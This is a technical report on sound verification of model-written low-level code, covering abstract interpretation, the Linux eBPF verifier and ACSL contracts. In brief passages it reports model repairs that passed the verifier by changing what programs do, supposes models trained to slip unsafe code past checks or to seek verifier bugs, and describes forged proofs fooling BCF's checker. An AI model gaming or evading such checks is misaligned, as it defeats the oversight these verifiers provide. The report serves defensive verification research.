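# Sound static analysis of low-level code written by language models: what a verifier can guarantee

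## What sound static analysis proves, and how it checks code from a language model

Static analysis means working out how a program will behave by examining its text, without running it. Compilers use it to decide which optimisations are safe, and programmers use separate tools, called static analysers, to look for mistakes. Most of these tools find some mistakes of a given kind but don't guarantee to find them all. A smaller group, called *sound* analysers, miss none, provided certain stated assumptions hold.

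The guarantee matters most for low-level code, which handles memory addresses and fixed-width integers directly and has no runtime system to catch a bad access. C is the standard example. Low-level code also includes the small programs that the Linux kernel loads into itself, the intermediate code that compilers work on, and GPU kernels, which are numerical routines that run on graphics processors. Language models now write all of these kinds of code.

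Writing past the end of an array in C is undefined behaviour, which means the C standard places no requirements on what happens. Signed integer overflow, the use of freed memory and many other operations are also undefined. The program may crash, overwrite a neighbouring variable or print the right answer, so the error can go unnoticed. Changing the compiler settings can change the outcome, because compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs.

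Memory errors and undefined operations are fairly common in model-written code. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest problems, most from three open-weight models and the rest from people. They compiled the programs with sanitizers, which add instructions that report a memory error or an undefined operation when it occurs. Among programs with at least one test to run, the sanitizers flagged 15.5% of the model-written ones and 4.3% of the human ones. The models tested (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the ratio may not hold for those.

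### False alarms and missed errors

From here on, a verifier is any tool that tries to prove a property of a program for all inputs. It either accepts the program, rejects it, or returns an inconclusive result because it ran out of time or could neither prove nor refute the property. A verifier is sound if every program it accepts has the property, under the verifier's stated assumptions.

The usual terms for an analyser's errors confuse people. An alarm is called a "positive", as in medical testing. A false positive is therefore an alarm about a program that has the property being checked (a false alarm), and a false negative is an acceptance of a program that lacks it (a missed error). An analyser with no false negatives misses no errors, but it may raise any number of false alarms. A verifier that rejected every program would be sound but useless. Where a guarantee is needed, an inconclusive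 answer must count as a rejection, because an unfinished proof doesn't establish the property.

A verifier's guarantee holds only under the stated assumptions. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026), a talk at the University of Tartu, gives a small example. A verifier proves that an absolute-value function never returns a negative number. When the same function in Java is run on 1,000 inputs, it differs from the verified version at −2,147,483,648, where it returns a negative number. The proof is correct for mathematical integers, but the positive counterpart of that input doesn't fit into 32 bits. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold: the verifier, its model of the machine, the specification, and whatever runs below the checked code.

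### Why no verifier gets every program right

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do when they run, no verifier can be sound, raise no false alarms and also finish on every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever writes outside an array. Suppose one could. Given any program A and input x, we could build a program T that runs A on x inside a simulator that itself makes no out-of-bounds accesses, then deliberately writes past the end of an array. T writes out of bounds exactly when A halts on x, so the checker's answer for T would tell us whether A halts on x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every A and x.

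The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, but there are so many that their finiteness helps only with small programs.

Every tool must therefore accept some limitation. Sound automatic analysers can raise false alarms, while ordinary bug-finding tools give up soundness. Other verifiers are not fully automatic and require hints from a person or, more recently, a model. A tool can also restrict the programs it accepts. Rice's theorem applies to the set of all programs, so it does not rule out a verifier that is exactly right on some useful class of them.

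### Abstract interpretation on an eight-element array

Patrick and Radhia Cousot worked out abstract interpretation, the main theory behind sound automatic analysers, in the late 1970s. The idea is to execute the program on descriptions of sets of values in place of the values themselves. The simplest useful description is an interval: [0, 7] stands for all the integers from 0 to 7. Take this loop:

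```c
int a[8];
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The valid indices are 0 to 7. Suppose that earlier code guarantees that n lies in [0, 8].

The analyser first reaches the top of the loop with i in [0, 0]. The test `i < n`, together with n ≤ 8, limits i to at most 7, so inside the body i is still in [0, 0]. The increment turns this into [1, 1]. Back at the top of the loop, i may be 0 (on first arrival) or 1 (after one iteration), and the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both, [0, 1]. The next round gives [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 8]. The test then limits the interval to [0, 7], the increment makes it [1, 8], and merging that with the initial [0, 0] gives [0, 8] again. Further rounds would give the same result, so the analyser has reached a fixed point, at which i lies in [0, 7] inside the body. Every access is therefore safe, and this one calculation covers all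 nine values of n.

If the limit were a million instead of 8, or unknown, raising the bound one step per round would take far too long or never end. Analysers therefore use *widening*. When a bound keeps growing from round to round, they raise it to infinity or to the next value on a preset list. This makes the analysis stop but gives a looser interval.

If the test is `i <= n` instead, it lets through values up to 8, so the interval in the body becomes [0, 8]. The analyser raises an alarm because 8 is not a valid index. The alarm is true, since the loop writes to `a[8]` when n = 8, though the program runs without error for the other eight values of n.

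For the third case, put the original test back and change the body:

```c
int j = 7 - i;
a[i + j] = 0;
```

The index i + j is always 7, but the analyser adds the interval [0, 7] for i to the interval [0, 7] it computes for j and gets [0, 14]. It therefore raises an alarm for an error that cannot occur in any execution. Each interval is exact on its own, but intervals describe each variable separately, so the analyser loses the link between i and j. A *relational* domain keeps constraints between variables. Octagons, a common choice, keep bounds on the sum and difference of any two variables, which is enough to record that i + j = 7 and avoid the false alarm.

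That extra precision takes more time to compute. *On the Relative Completeness of Bytecode Analysis versus Source Code Analysis* (Logozzo and Fähndrich, 2008) states that analysis with intervals takes time linear in the number of variables. With polyhedra, which allow linear constraints among any number of variables, the time is exponential.

What makes the method sound is a condition on every single operation, which Vojdani writes as

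f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every abstract input a.

Here a is a description such as an interval, γ(a) is the set of values it stands for, f is the real operation and f♯ is the analyser's version of it. The real results must all lie inside the set the analyser computes. For the operation "subtract from 7" and the input [0, 7], the answer [0, 7] is exact, [0, 20] is imprecise but sound, and [1, 7] is a soundness bug because it omits 0, the result when i = 7. Such bugs are easy to introduce in fixed-width arithmetic. On a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around, adding 1 to the interval [0, 2³¹ − 1] can also produce −2³¹, so an analyser that returns [1, 2³¹] is unsound.

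Compiling code can also make it harder to analyse. At source level, the condition x − y ≤ 7 relates two variables, and a lightweight relational domain can store it. The compiler splits it into t₁ = x − y, then t₂ = (t₁ ≤ 7), then a branch on t₂. The first step involves three variables, more than the domain can relate, so the analyser can't infer anything about x and y from the branch. Logozzo and Fähndrich encountered this problem while building Clousot, an analyser for .NET bytecode. They solved it by tracking expressions symbolically, so that Clousot expands t₂ back into x − y ≤ 7 before passing it to the numerical domain. When they switched off some of their refinements, precision on the array accesses of the main .NET library fell by 10%, which meant more than 1,400 false alarms.

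### Four kinds of checker

Tools based on abstract interpretation need no written specification to check for undefined behaviour, because the language already defines which operations are forbidden. Frama-C/Eva and Astrée check C this way, and Airbus is among Astrée's main industrial users. Not every tool built on the technique is sound. AdaCore's *Abstract Interpretation vs Agentic AI* (2026), a vendor's post, warns that above roughly 100,000 lines such tools use summaries and other shortcuts and may then miss problems. Summaries don't have to make a tool unsound, since they can over-approximate a program's behaviour, but a buyer has to find out whether a particular tool is sound.

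Deductive verification checks a program against a contract, which consists of a precondition that callers must satisfy and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns. Loops usually need an invariant as well, a statement that holds on every iteration. For the first array loop, `0 <= i <= n` is enough. The verifier turns these into *proof obligations*, logical statements that an automatic solver must prove one by one. For the array loop, the solver must prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each iteration preserves it, and that together with the loop test it keeps the index in range. *Preguss* (2025) shows a C absolute-value function with the precondition that x is greater than the smallest representable integer. The call `abs(42)` satisfies this precondition, while `abs(INT_MIN)` violates it. Contracts can express far more than the absence of crashes, but a proof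 covers only what the contract states. For example, Vojdani replaces the body of an absolute-value function with `return 0`, and the function still satisfies the postcondition that the result is not negative.

Bounded checking unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives a solver one large formula, whose solutions are the executions within the bound that violate the property. Any solution the solver finds is a concrete counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for every execution within the bound, but the result doesn't cover longer executions. For example, if the checker unrolls the faulty loop above (`i <= n`) eight times, it covers i = 0 to 7 and reports success, but the bad write happens on the ninth iteration. An additional check can close this gap by proving that the loop can't run past the bound. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo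 and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 such verification set-ups in 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Loop bounds appeared in 54% of them, assumptions about the inputs in 63%, and simplified stand-ins for other functions in 31.2%. Any of these can exclude the execution that contains the bug. In 35 cases, the property as written differed from what its author seems to have meant.

Translation validation uses an existing program, the *reference program*, as the specification. The verifier tries to prove that on every input the new program does something the reference could have done. The name comes from compilers, where it is often easier to check each translation than to prove the whole compiler correct. With the first array loop as the reference, a version that counts downwards would pass. A version that always clears all eight elements would fail at n = 3, because it changes elements that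 the reference leaves alone. Any faults in the reference become part of the specification. If the reference has undefined behaviour on some input, the new program may do anything on that input, because the language permits any behaviour there.

### Testing and ordinary bug-finders

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and shows how it behaves on those inputs. The faulty loop fails for one of the nine values of n, and a tester would probably try that value. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Sanitizers reveal more about each run but don't increase the number of inputs tested.

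Mahmud and colleagues could compare the sanitizers with ESBMC, a bounded checker, on 4,962 of their programs. The sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were flagged by both. The results differ partly because ESBMC examines inputs nobody tested, presumably including some that the contest rules forbid. Of the full 8,918 programs, ESBMC passed 1,501 and failed 2,058. It gave no verdict on the remaining 60% because it timed out after a minute, couldn't parse the code, or in a few cases aborted. The passes hold only for up to ten iterations of each loop, since the additional check on the bound was off.

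Unlike sound analysis, most of what industry calls static analysis searches for patterns that often accompany bugs. A Dagstuhl seminar on sound analysis in October 2025 described industry as favouring such shallow analyses. They miss errors, and recent measurements suggest that they miss many. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three widely used tools, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 C and C++ snapshots, half of them vulnerable and half taken just after the fix. They measured whether vulnerable snapshots drew more alarms than fixed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Every version of every tool scored between 0.495 and 0.526. The comparison is hard because the vulnerable and fixed snapshots can differ by a few lines, and an alarm anywhere in the changed files counted. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the logs contained parser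 or timeout problems, yet every run reported success, which may matter more than the scores to anyone who treats a lack of alarms as approval.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well static analysis detects library hallucinations, which are calls to functions or parameters that don't exist, in model-written code. The researchers had six models write Python for three benchmarks and checked the results with several methods, including the type checkers Mypy and Pyright. They report that static tools detected 16 to 70% of all errors and 14 to 85% of the hallucinations, depending on model and benchmark. Two of their detailed results are above the reported range for all errors, 81% for Mypy and 82% for Pyright. Both are for GPT-4's answers to one benchmark, where fewer than half of the programs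 that either tool flagged contained an error. The researchers also examined 600 missed or caught hallucinations by hand and judged that a static method could plausibly catch between 48.5 and 77% of them. The models are old (GPT-4 and Claude 3 are the strongest), and Python is a bad case for static checking because types are often unknown before the program runs. The figures are therefore weak evidence about C, but they show that ordinary static checking can fall far short of a guarantee.

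### The generate-and-check loop

A sound verifier can check each program a language model writes, so that only accepted programs go into use. If the verifier rejects a program, the system can generate a new one or send the verifier's report back to the model for repair. *VeCoGen* (2024) describes an early, fully automatic version of this process for C with formal specifications, which solved 13 of 15 programming-contest problems.

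A sound verifier can check code from a language model because its guarantee covers every program it accepts, regardless of where the program came from. A weak model, or one trained to slip bad memory accesses past the check, will have more programs rejected. Any program the verifier accepts still has the checked property, as long as the trusted base is correct, and the model is not part of that base. The guarantee covers only the checked property, so a program with no bad memory accesses can still compute the wrong thing.

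The argument fails if a bug-finder replaces the sound verifier, even on a benchmark that favors the bug-finder. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) checked model-written Python with Semgrep and Bandit. On a benchmark whose tasks were selected because such tools raise alarms on them, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced 211 working programs over three runs, and an LLM judge considered 45.5% of them insecure. The published percentages imply that a rule of accepting only programs that draw no alarm would have rejected 189 of the 211, and that about 6 of the remaining 22 would still have been insecure. The count of 6 is rough because the LLM judge agreed with each of two human experts only about 73% of the time. On a second benchmark, without that selection, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs that worked.

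Using a second language model as the judge has the same problem. *Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives a small C program in which every chat model tried reported an integer overflow, while ESBMC verified in 0.73 seconds that there was none. Those models are dated, and a false alarm is less harmful than a missed bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision about which warnings to discard, it discarded between 11 and 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. In the paper's own system, Evident, a model prepares the material and Frama-C/Eva makes the decision. With GPT-5.5, Evident discarded 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. The methods that trusted the model had overall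 accuracy 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than Evident's, but accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, and discarding a real bug is much worse than keeping a false alarm.

Evident also shows that the guarantee depends on a harness written by the model. Eva can't analyse a whole kernel, so the model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the relevant inputs and calls the suspicious code, and Eva analyses that. One of the real bugs involves an array of 16 elements. The driver rejects any requested count above 16, but the count is a signed 64-bit number, so −(2³² − 17) passes the test and becomes 17 when the driver copies it into a 32-bit integer. A model could easily write a harness that keeps the count between 0 and 16, as in normal use. Eva would then correctly prove the harness safe, but the driver would still have the bug. Li and colleagues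 restrict how the model may set up inputs and check each harness against the original warning, though they acknowledge that these checks don't prove the harness faithful. Evident missed none of 40 bugs, which is a good result but is still statistically compatible with a true miss rate of around 7%.

So a language model can stay outside the trusted base only if it writes nothing that the verifier assumes without checking. Harnesses, contracts and assumptions about inputs must all be checked separately, by a person or by another proof. A model can even write parts of the analyser if those parts are checked too. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model proposes the analyser's version of an operation, the f♯ above, and a solver must prove the soundness condition for all abstract inputs before the proposal is accepted. Human-written analysers don't always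 meet that standard. The verifier in the Linux kernel, for example, has had soundness bugs.

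## Linux kernel extensions and the eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel has a built-in verifier for eBPF programs, which are small programs that a privileged user loads into the running kernel to filter network packets, trace system activity or enforce a security policy. Code inside the kernel can overwrite the kernel's memory, so a single bad write can crash the machine. The kernel therefore loads an eBPF program only if the verifier accepts it.

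*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an eBPF program gets into the kernel. The developer usually writes it in C or Rust, and a compiler turns it into bytecode for an abstract machine with eleven 64-bit registers and a fixed-size stack. The kernel verifies the bytecode, translates it into native machine code and attaches it to a hook, an event such as a system call or the arrival of a packet. The program can call only certain kernel functions, known as helpers. It stores persistent data in maps, tables that ordinary programs outside the kernel can also use.

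The core of a simple packet filter, which drops UDP traffic and lets everything else through, looks like this in C:

```c
struct ethhdr *eth = data;
struct iphdr *ip = data + 14;
if (data + 34 > data_end)
    return XDP_PASS;
if (eth->h_proto == bpf_htons(ETH_P_IP) &&
    ip->protocol == IPPROTO_UDP)
    return XDP_DROP;
return XDP_PASS;
```

Here `data` points to the start of the packet and `data_end` points just past its end. An Ethernet header takes 14 bytes and an IPv4 header at least 20, so the program checks that the packet holds at least 34 bytes before it reads either header.

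### How the verifier checks a program

The verifier first determines which instructions can follow each instruction. It rejects programs that contain unreachable instructions or loops it can't prove will end.

The verifier then analyzes the bytecode by abstract interpretation, one path at a time, whereas the analysis of the array loop in the previous section merged the values from all iterations into one interval. When the verifier reaches a conditional jump whose outcome it can't predict, it copies its current state, follows one branch and saves the other for later. On each branch, it updates the state with what the condition's outcome implies.

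The verifier records whether each register holds a plain number or a pointer. For a pointer, it also records the kind of memory referred to, the offset, and how many bytes are safe to read. In the packet filter, `data` starts out as a packet pointer with no readable bytes. On the path where the length test lets the program continue, the packet has at least 34 bytes, so the verifier marks the first 34 as readable. The protocol field is at byte 23, so the verifier accepts the read. Without the test, the verifier would reject the program, even on a network where every packet is longer than 34 bytes.

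*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the verifier describes each plain number in five ways at once. Four are intervals that bound the full 64 bits and the lower 32 bits, each read as a signed and as an unsigned number. The fifth records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so the pattern 01x0 stands for 0100 or 0110 (4 or 6). Known bits help with masks such as `i & 7`, which clears all but the lowest three bits, so the result is a valid index into an eight-element array even if `i` could be any number.

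The verifier also uses each description to tighten the other. If the interval is [2, 6] and the bits are 01x0, it can raise the lower bound to 4. But this exchange is incomplete. Suppose the interval is [10, 14] and the bits are 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both, but the verifier stops at [10, 13], which is sound but looser than necessary, because it passes only outer bounds and shared leading bits between the two descriptions.

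A program with twenty independent branches can have over a million paths, so following each one separately takes a lot of computation. The verifier therefore saves its state at certain points. If it reaches one of these points again in a state that is equivalent for safety purposes, ignoring values that the rest of the program never uses, it stops exploring that path. It also limits the total number of instructions it will explore and rejects any program that exceeds the limit, so the kernel treats an inconclusive result as a rejection.

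### What acceptance promises

An accepted program should access only permitted memory, use pointers according to their types, release the locks and objects it acquires, call only permitted helpers, and terminate. Gbadamosi and colleagues also list protection against leaking kernel memory, including a ban on reading uninitialised parts of the stack. As Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) note in *HEIMDALL*, the kernel deliberately waives this ban for users with a particular tracing privilege, and many tracing tools run with that privilege.

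The verifier does not check whether a program does what it was written to do. If a programmer swapped `XDP_DROP` and `XDP_PASS` in the filter above, the verifier would still accept it, and the filter would pass the traffic it was meant to block and drop the rest.

Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs of this general kind in real, human-written eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. BMC, a cache for the Memcached database, attaches programs to two sorts of network hook. A return value of 2 tells the kernel to pass a packet on at the first and to drop it at the second. BMC returned the first hook's "pass" constant at the second, so it dropped packets it should have passed on. Two disk-tracing tools cut command names short because they used the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of the 16-byte array it pointed to.

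One of the more serious bugs was in a tool that records shell commands. It filled in part of an 84-byte record and then sent the whole record out of the kernel. The unfilled part contained leftover data, including kernel addresses that Linux randomises at boot to make attacks harder. The write stayed inside the program's own buffer, so no memory access was out of bounds. Developers have since fixed eight of the nine bugs.

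### Model-written programs that pass the verifier

Language models have written eBPF programs since at least 2023, when KEN, later called KGent, used a language-model agent to turn plain-language requests into kernel extensions. In Dasu and colleagues' test set, sample programs from that project average about 40 lines, while those from a widely used collection of tracing tools average 175.

Dasu and colleagues' system, Heimdall, uses a language model to translate existing eBPF programs from C into Rust. The Rust code uses Aya, a library whose typed interfaces preserve information lost when C is compiled to bytecode. A C program, for example, can ignore a helper's error code and continue with a half-filled buffer. In Aya, the helper returns a result type that represents either success or an error, and Heimdall rejects translations that discard the error.

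The Heimdall evaluation covered 51 programs in 11 settings, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and produced 561 translations. The kernel's verifier accepted 520 of them, but only 273 of those also followed Heimdall's rules for safe use of Aya and behaved like the original C program. The other 247, or 47% of the accepted programs, failed at least one of these two checks. When coding agents worked without Heimdall, the kernel accepted 71 to 96% of their translations, depending on the model, but only 4 to 12% passed all three checks. Some of that low pass rate reflects Aya rules the agents had not been given, but only 12 to 22% of their translations were equivalent to the original program, regardless of those rules.

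The most common rule violation shows why a typed interface matters. A tracing tool often has a setting, such as which process to watch, that the user supplies before it starts. Aya has a dedicated way to read such settings, but models tended to declare an ordinary variable and read it directly. The resulting program compiles and loads, but it may run with its built-in default instead of the user's choice. Among translations that failed on equivalence, the largest group stored wrong values in maps. Another 27% of the equivalence failures kept data in a map where the original used a global variable, or the reverse. This may be harmless inside the kernel, but it can cause problems for a program outside the kernel that looks for the data in its original location.

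Heimdall's equivalence check is a form of translation validation, with the C program as the reference. It works on bytecode because both versions compile to the same instruction set, so the check doesn't have to handle differences between the two languages. A symbolic executor runs each program with unknowns in place of inputs. For every path, it records the condition for taking that path, the return value, the final contents of the maps, and any events the program sends.

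Maps need some care, because the keys may themselves be unknown. Suppose a program stores 5 under key a and then 9 under key b. A later lookup of k gives 9 if k = b, otherwise 5 if k = a, otherwise whatever the map held before. Written in that order, newest write first, the expression is right even when a and b turn out to be equal. Heimdall builds such an expression for each map in each program and then tries to prove that

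Φ(x) ⇒ out_C(x) = out_R(x) and map_C(x, k) = map_R(x, k), for every input x and every key k.

Here, out is the return value together with the events, and C and R refer to the two programs. An automatic solver searches for values of x and k that make the statement false. If it proves that no such values exist, Heimdall reports the translation as verified.

The condition Φ requires every helper call to succeed and uninitialised memory to read as zero. Without it, a Rust program that handles an error properly would count as different from a C program that ignores the error. Because of Φ, "verified" doesn't cover what happens when a helper fails. For those cases, Heimdall relies on the Rust type system and its own rules, which can force the program to handle an error but can't ensure that it does so sensibly.

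When the solver finds a difference, a language model decides which program is at fault. If it picks the translation, Heimdall sends the counterexample back for another attempt. If it picks the C program, Heimdall stops and reports a possible bug to the developer. A wrong decision can waste effort or make Heimdall report a translation error as a bug in the C program, but it can't make Heimdall mark the translation as "verified".

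With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, Heimdall verified 109 of 115 programs at an average cost of $3.04 per program. The other six were too large for the symbolic executor to finish, although it verified parts of three. The trusted base now includes that executor and its models of 56 helpers. Heimdall checks concurrency only roughly, by comparing the number of atomic instructions in the two versions. To test the whole system, the researchers ran ten verified translations against their originals 100 times each, and the outputs they compared matched every time.

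### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

The verifier's false alarms create a good deal of work for developers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of Cilium (a networking system), Aya and Katran (Meta's load balancer) and found 72 commits in which developers had changed a safe program because the verifier rejected it.

The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program to fit the verifier's limits. BMC needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven. In 22 cases, developers rewrote the source to make the compiler emit different bytecode. For example, one Cilium program read a packet pointer from a field declared as a 32-bit integer. The compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the value as a plain number and rejected its use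 as an address. The developers moved the load into inline assembly, which the compiler leaves unchanged. Another 15 cases restructured code to help the verifier keep track of values, and nine worked around bugs in the verifier. Jia and colleagues searched for such commits by keyword, so their counts describe how developers respond to false alarms but don't measure how common those alarms are.

Vishwanathan and colleagues trace one long-running problem to branches that can never execute. Suppose a register holds 15, the verifier tracks it with the interval [0, 15] and the known bits 1111, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the branch where the test succeeds as possible and cut the interval to [0, 10]. It then used the known bits to raise the lower bound to 15, which produced the empty interval [15, 10].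 An empty interval means that no execution reaches the branch, but the verifier reset the register to "any value" and kept going. It could then reject the program for an error in code that never runs.

Faults of this kind persisted in the kernel for over three years. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost network connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a fast test for such contradictions, and it lets the verifier drop the branch at once. The test adds 1.48% to verification time on average. The kernel has adopted one component, the operation that finds the next number matching a pattern of known bits.

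### Repairing a rejected program with a language model

The verifier's error message is often little help to a model that has to repair a rejected program. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and could reproduce 235 rejections on a single kernel version. The source code was wrong in 191 of them. The other 44 had correct source code and needed a fix in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

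In 47% of the rejections the kernel returned the error code EINVAL, "invalid argument", which does little to narrow down the cause. The accompanying log ends with a more specific message, but these messages are ambiguous too. The most common one, that the program used a plain number as an address, appeared in 28 rejections with nine different root causes. Ten of the twelve root causes in the whole collection are specific to eBPF, so general programming knowledge is of limited help in diagnosing them.

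The message also points to the wrong place. In one example, the program computes a pointer to a UDP header from either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header, checks it against the end of the packet, and reads a field. The compiler merged the two cases so that, on one path, the verifier recorded the pointer's register as the plain number 40. The verifier did not report the error until the read, several instructions later. Its log contains its state after each instruction. Zheng and colleagues' tool, bpfix, uses these states to find where the program established the fact the verifier needed (here, that the register holds a packet pointer) and where it lost that fact. It prints both places with a suggestion.

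The researchers asked three models to repair 75 broken programs, each supplied with either the raw log or bpfix's report. A repair counted only if the program loaded and passed tests of its behaviour.

| Model | Repaired from the raw log | Repaired with bpfix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

Success rates with the raw log ranged from 0 to 37%, and bpfix added 11 to 21 percentage points. When each model got a second attempt, the advantage shrank for GLM 5.2, to 52 repairs with bpfix against 47 with the raw log. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current systems would probably have higher success rates.

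GLM 5.2, working from the raw log, produced 64 programs that the kernel accepted, but 36 of them failed the tests. Qwen3.6 produced 53 accepted programs, of which 31 failed. More than half of the accepted repairs were wrong. A model can satisfy the verifier by changing what the program does, and a pipeline that checks only for acceptance will not detect the change.

### Letting a program bring its own proof

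Some false alarms arise because the verifier describes each register separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes `usize` bytes, at most 800, at the start of the buffer, then writes at most 800 − `usize` bytes at position `usize`. The second write always ends at or before byte 800. The verifier, however, records only that the position and the length are each in [0, 800]. It adds the two ranges, gets [0, 1600], and rejects the program. This is the same kind of false alarm as the index i + j in the previous section, and a relational domain would avoid it. Running such a domain inside the kernel would be slow and would add a lot of complicated code.

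A 2025 proposal, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), moves the hard reasoning out of the kernel. When the verifier can't prove a safety condition C on a path with condition P, it produces the formula P ∧ ¬C, which describes an execution that takes the path and violates C. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula has no solution. The kernel then checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and continues verification if the proof is valid. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. According to Cai and colleagues, BCF and a related system that produces the proofs at compile time have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

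The kernel checks the solver's proof, so the solver doesn't have to be trusted. A language model could supply the proof instead, and it wouldn't have to be trusted either. The proof checker does have to be trusted. In BCF, it is about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it.

The clearest soundness error is that BCF's checker didn't check the conclusions of some proof steps. Each step names a rule, refers to earlier steps as premises and gives a conclusion. The checker has to confirm that the rule yields this conclusion from these premises. If it does so for every step, a contradiction at the end shows that the formula has no solution, where a solution would be an unsafe execution. For some rules, BCF's checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the proof supplied. A single false conclusion accepted this way can lead to a contradiction even when the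 formula has a solution. Cai and colleagues confirmed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. Even the genuine proof for the 800-byte buffer contains an unchecked step, so BCF's acceptance of that program, which is safe, rested partly on trust in the solver.

Keel is a replacement checker with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. Keel still depends on the kernel's verifier to produce the right formula, on a correct model of C and the kernel functions it calls, and on the compiler.

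### Soundness bugs in the verifier and in LLVM

The kernel's verifier is much larger than BCF's checker. Its main file had more than 15,000 lines when Hung and Amiri Sani studied it in *BRF* (2023). Dasu and colleagues report that the verifier accounts for more published vulnerabilities than any other part of the eBPF subsystem.

Researchers have proved part of the eBPF verifier correct. Agni, a verification tool from the same line of work as Vishwanathan and colleagues' paper, translates the kernel's code for arithmetic and conditional jumps into logic. It has proved, for versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1, that these operations never exclude a value that can occur. For a jump, the theorem is that if a value fits the verifier's description beforehand and satisfies the condition, it also fits the description on that branch afterwards. No value satisfies the condition on a branch that can't execute,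 so the theorem holds trivially there, even with the empty interval [15, 10], and the proofs didn't reveal the problem. Agni's result covers only the calculation of ranges and known bits, so the rules for pointers and for skipping equivalent states need separate arguments.

LLVM, the compiler framework that most eBPF developers use, also tracks known bits and integer ranges, and its bug history gives some idea of how often such calculations go wrong. In *Testing Static Analyses for Precision and Soundness*, Taneja, Liu and Regehr (2020) counted 81 soundness bugs that developers had fixed in this widely used code since 2010: 55 in the analyses of bits and similar properties, 23 in the analysis of ranges, and three in an analysis of which bits matter to a result. The count includes only bugs that somebody noticed, and it can't be used to estimate a rate for the kernel. Taneja and colleagues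 also used a solver to compute the most precise correct answers for code fragments from a standard benchmark suite, and compared LLVM's answers with these. They found no new soundness bugs, though the method did catch old ones when the researchers reintroduced them.

A bug in LLVM can make an eBPF program wrong, but the program must still pass the kernel's verifier, which checks the safety of the compiled bytecode. Errors below the verifier can still compromise safety, because the kernel has to translate accepted bytecode into machine code, and the program calls helpers and uses maps that are ordinary kernel code. Linux 5.15 had 175 helpers and 29 kinds of map. Hung and Amiri Sani generated random programs that pass the verifier, ran them, and found four vulnerabilities in these lower layers.

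Jia and colleagues note that eBPF in practice now aims to stop mistakes by trusted users, and no longer to contain hostile programs. That is a weaker aim than the previous section's argument about untrusted models requires. A model that only makes unintended errors will seldom hit a soundness bug in the verifier by chance, though the risk grows if a system keeps submitting new programs until the verifier accepts one. eBPF no longer claims to defend against a model that has learned to look for such bugs.

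## Embedded C checked against written contracts

The kernel's verifier can accept a packet filter that drops the wrong packets, because it has no description of what the filter should do. In embedded C, which runs controllers in vehicles and machines, developers can supply that description as a contract for each function. A deductive verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract. Several research systems check model-written C this way, and how much their proofs guarantee depends heavily on who wrote the contract.

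### A contract in ACSL

The standard contract language for C is ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language. Its contracts are written in special comments, which the compiler ignores. *VeCoGen* introduces ACSL with a function that adds two integers between 0 and 1,000 and stores the sum through a pointer. The variant below drops the upper limit, so the sum may not fit into an `int`. In that case, the function *saturates*, which means it stores `INT_MAX`, the largest `int`.

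```c
/*@ requires x >= 0 && y >= 0;
    requires \valid(result);
    assigns *result;
    ensures x + y <= INT_MAX ==> *result == x + y;
    ensures x + y >  INT_MAX ==> *result == INT_MAX;
*/
void add_saturating(int x, int y, int *result)
{
    if (x > INT_MAX - y)
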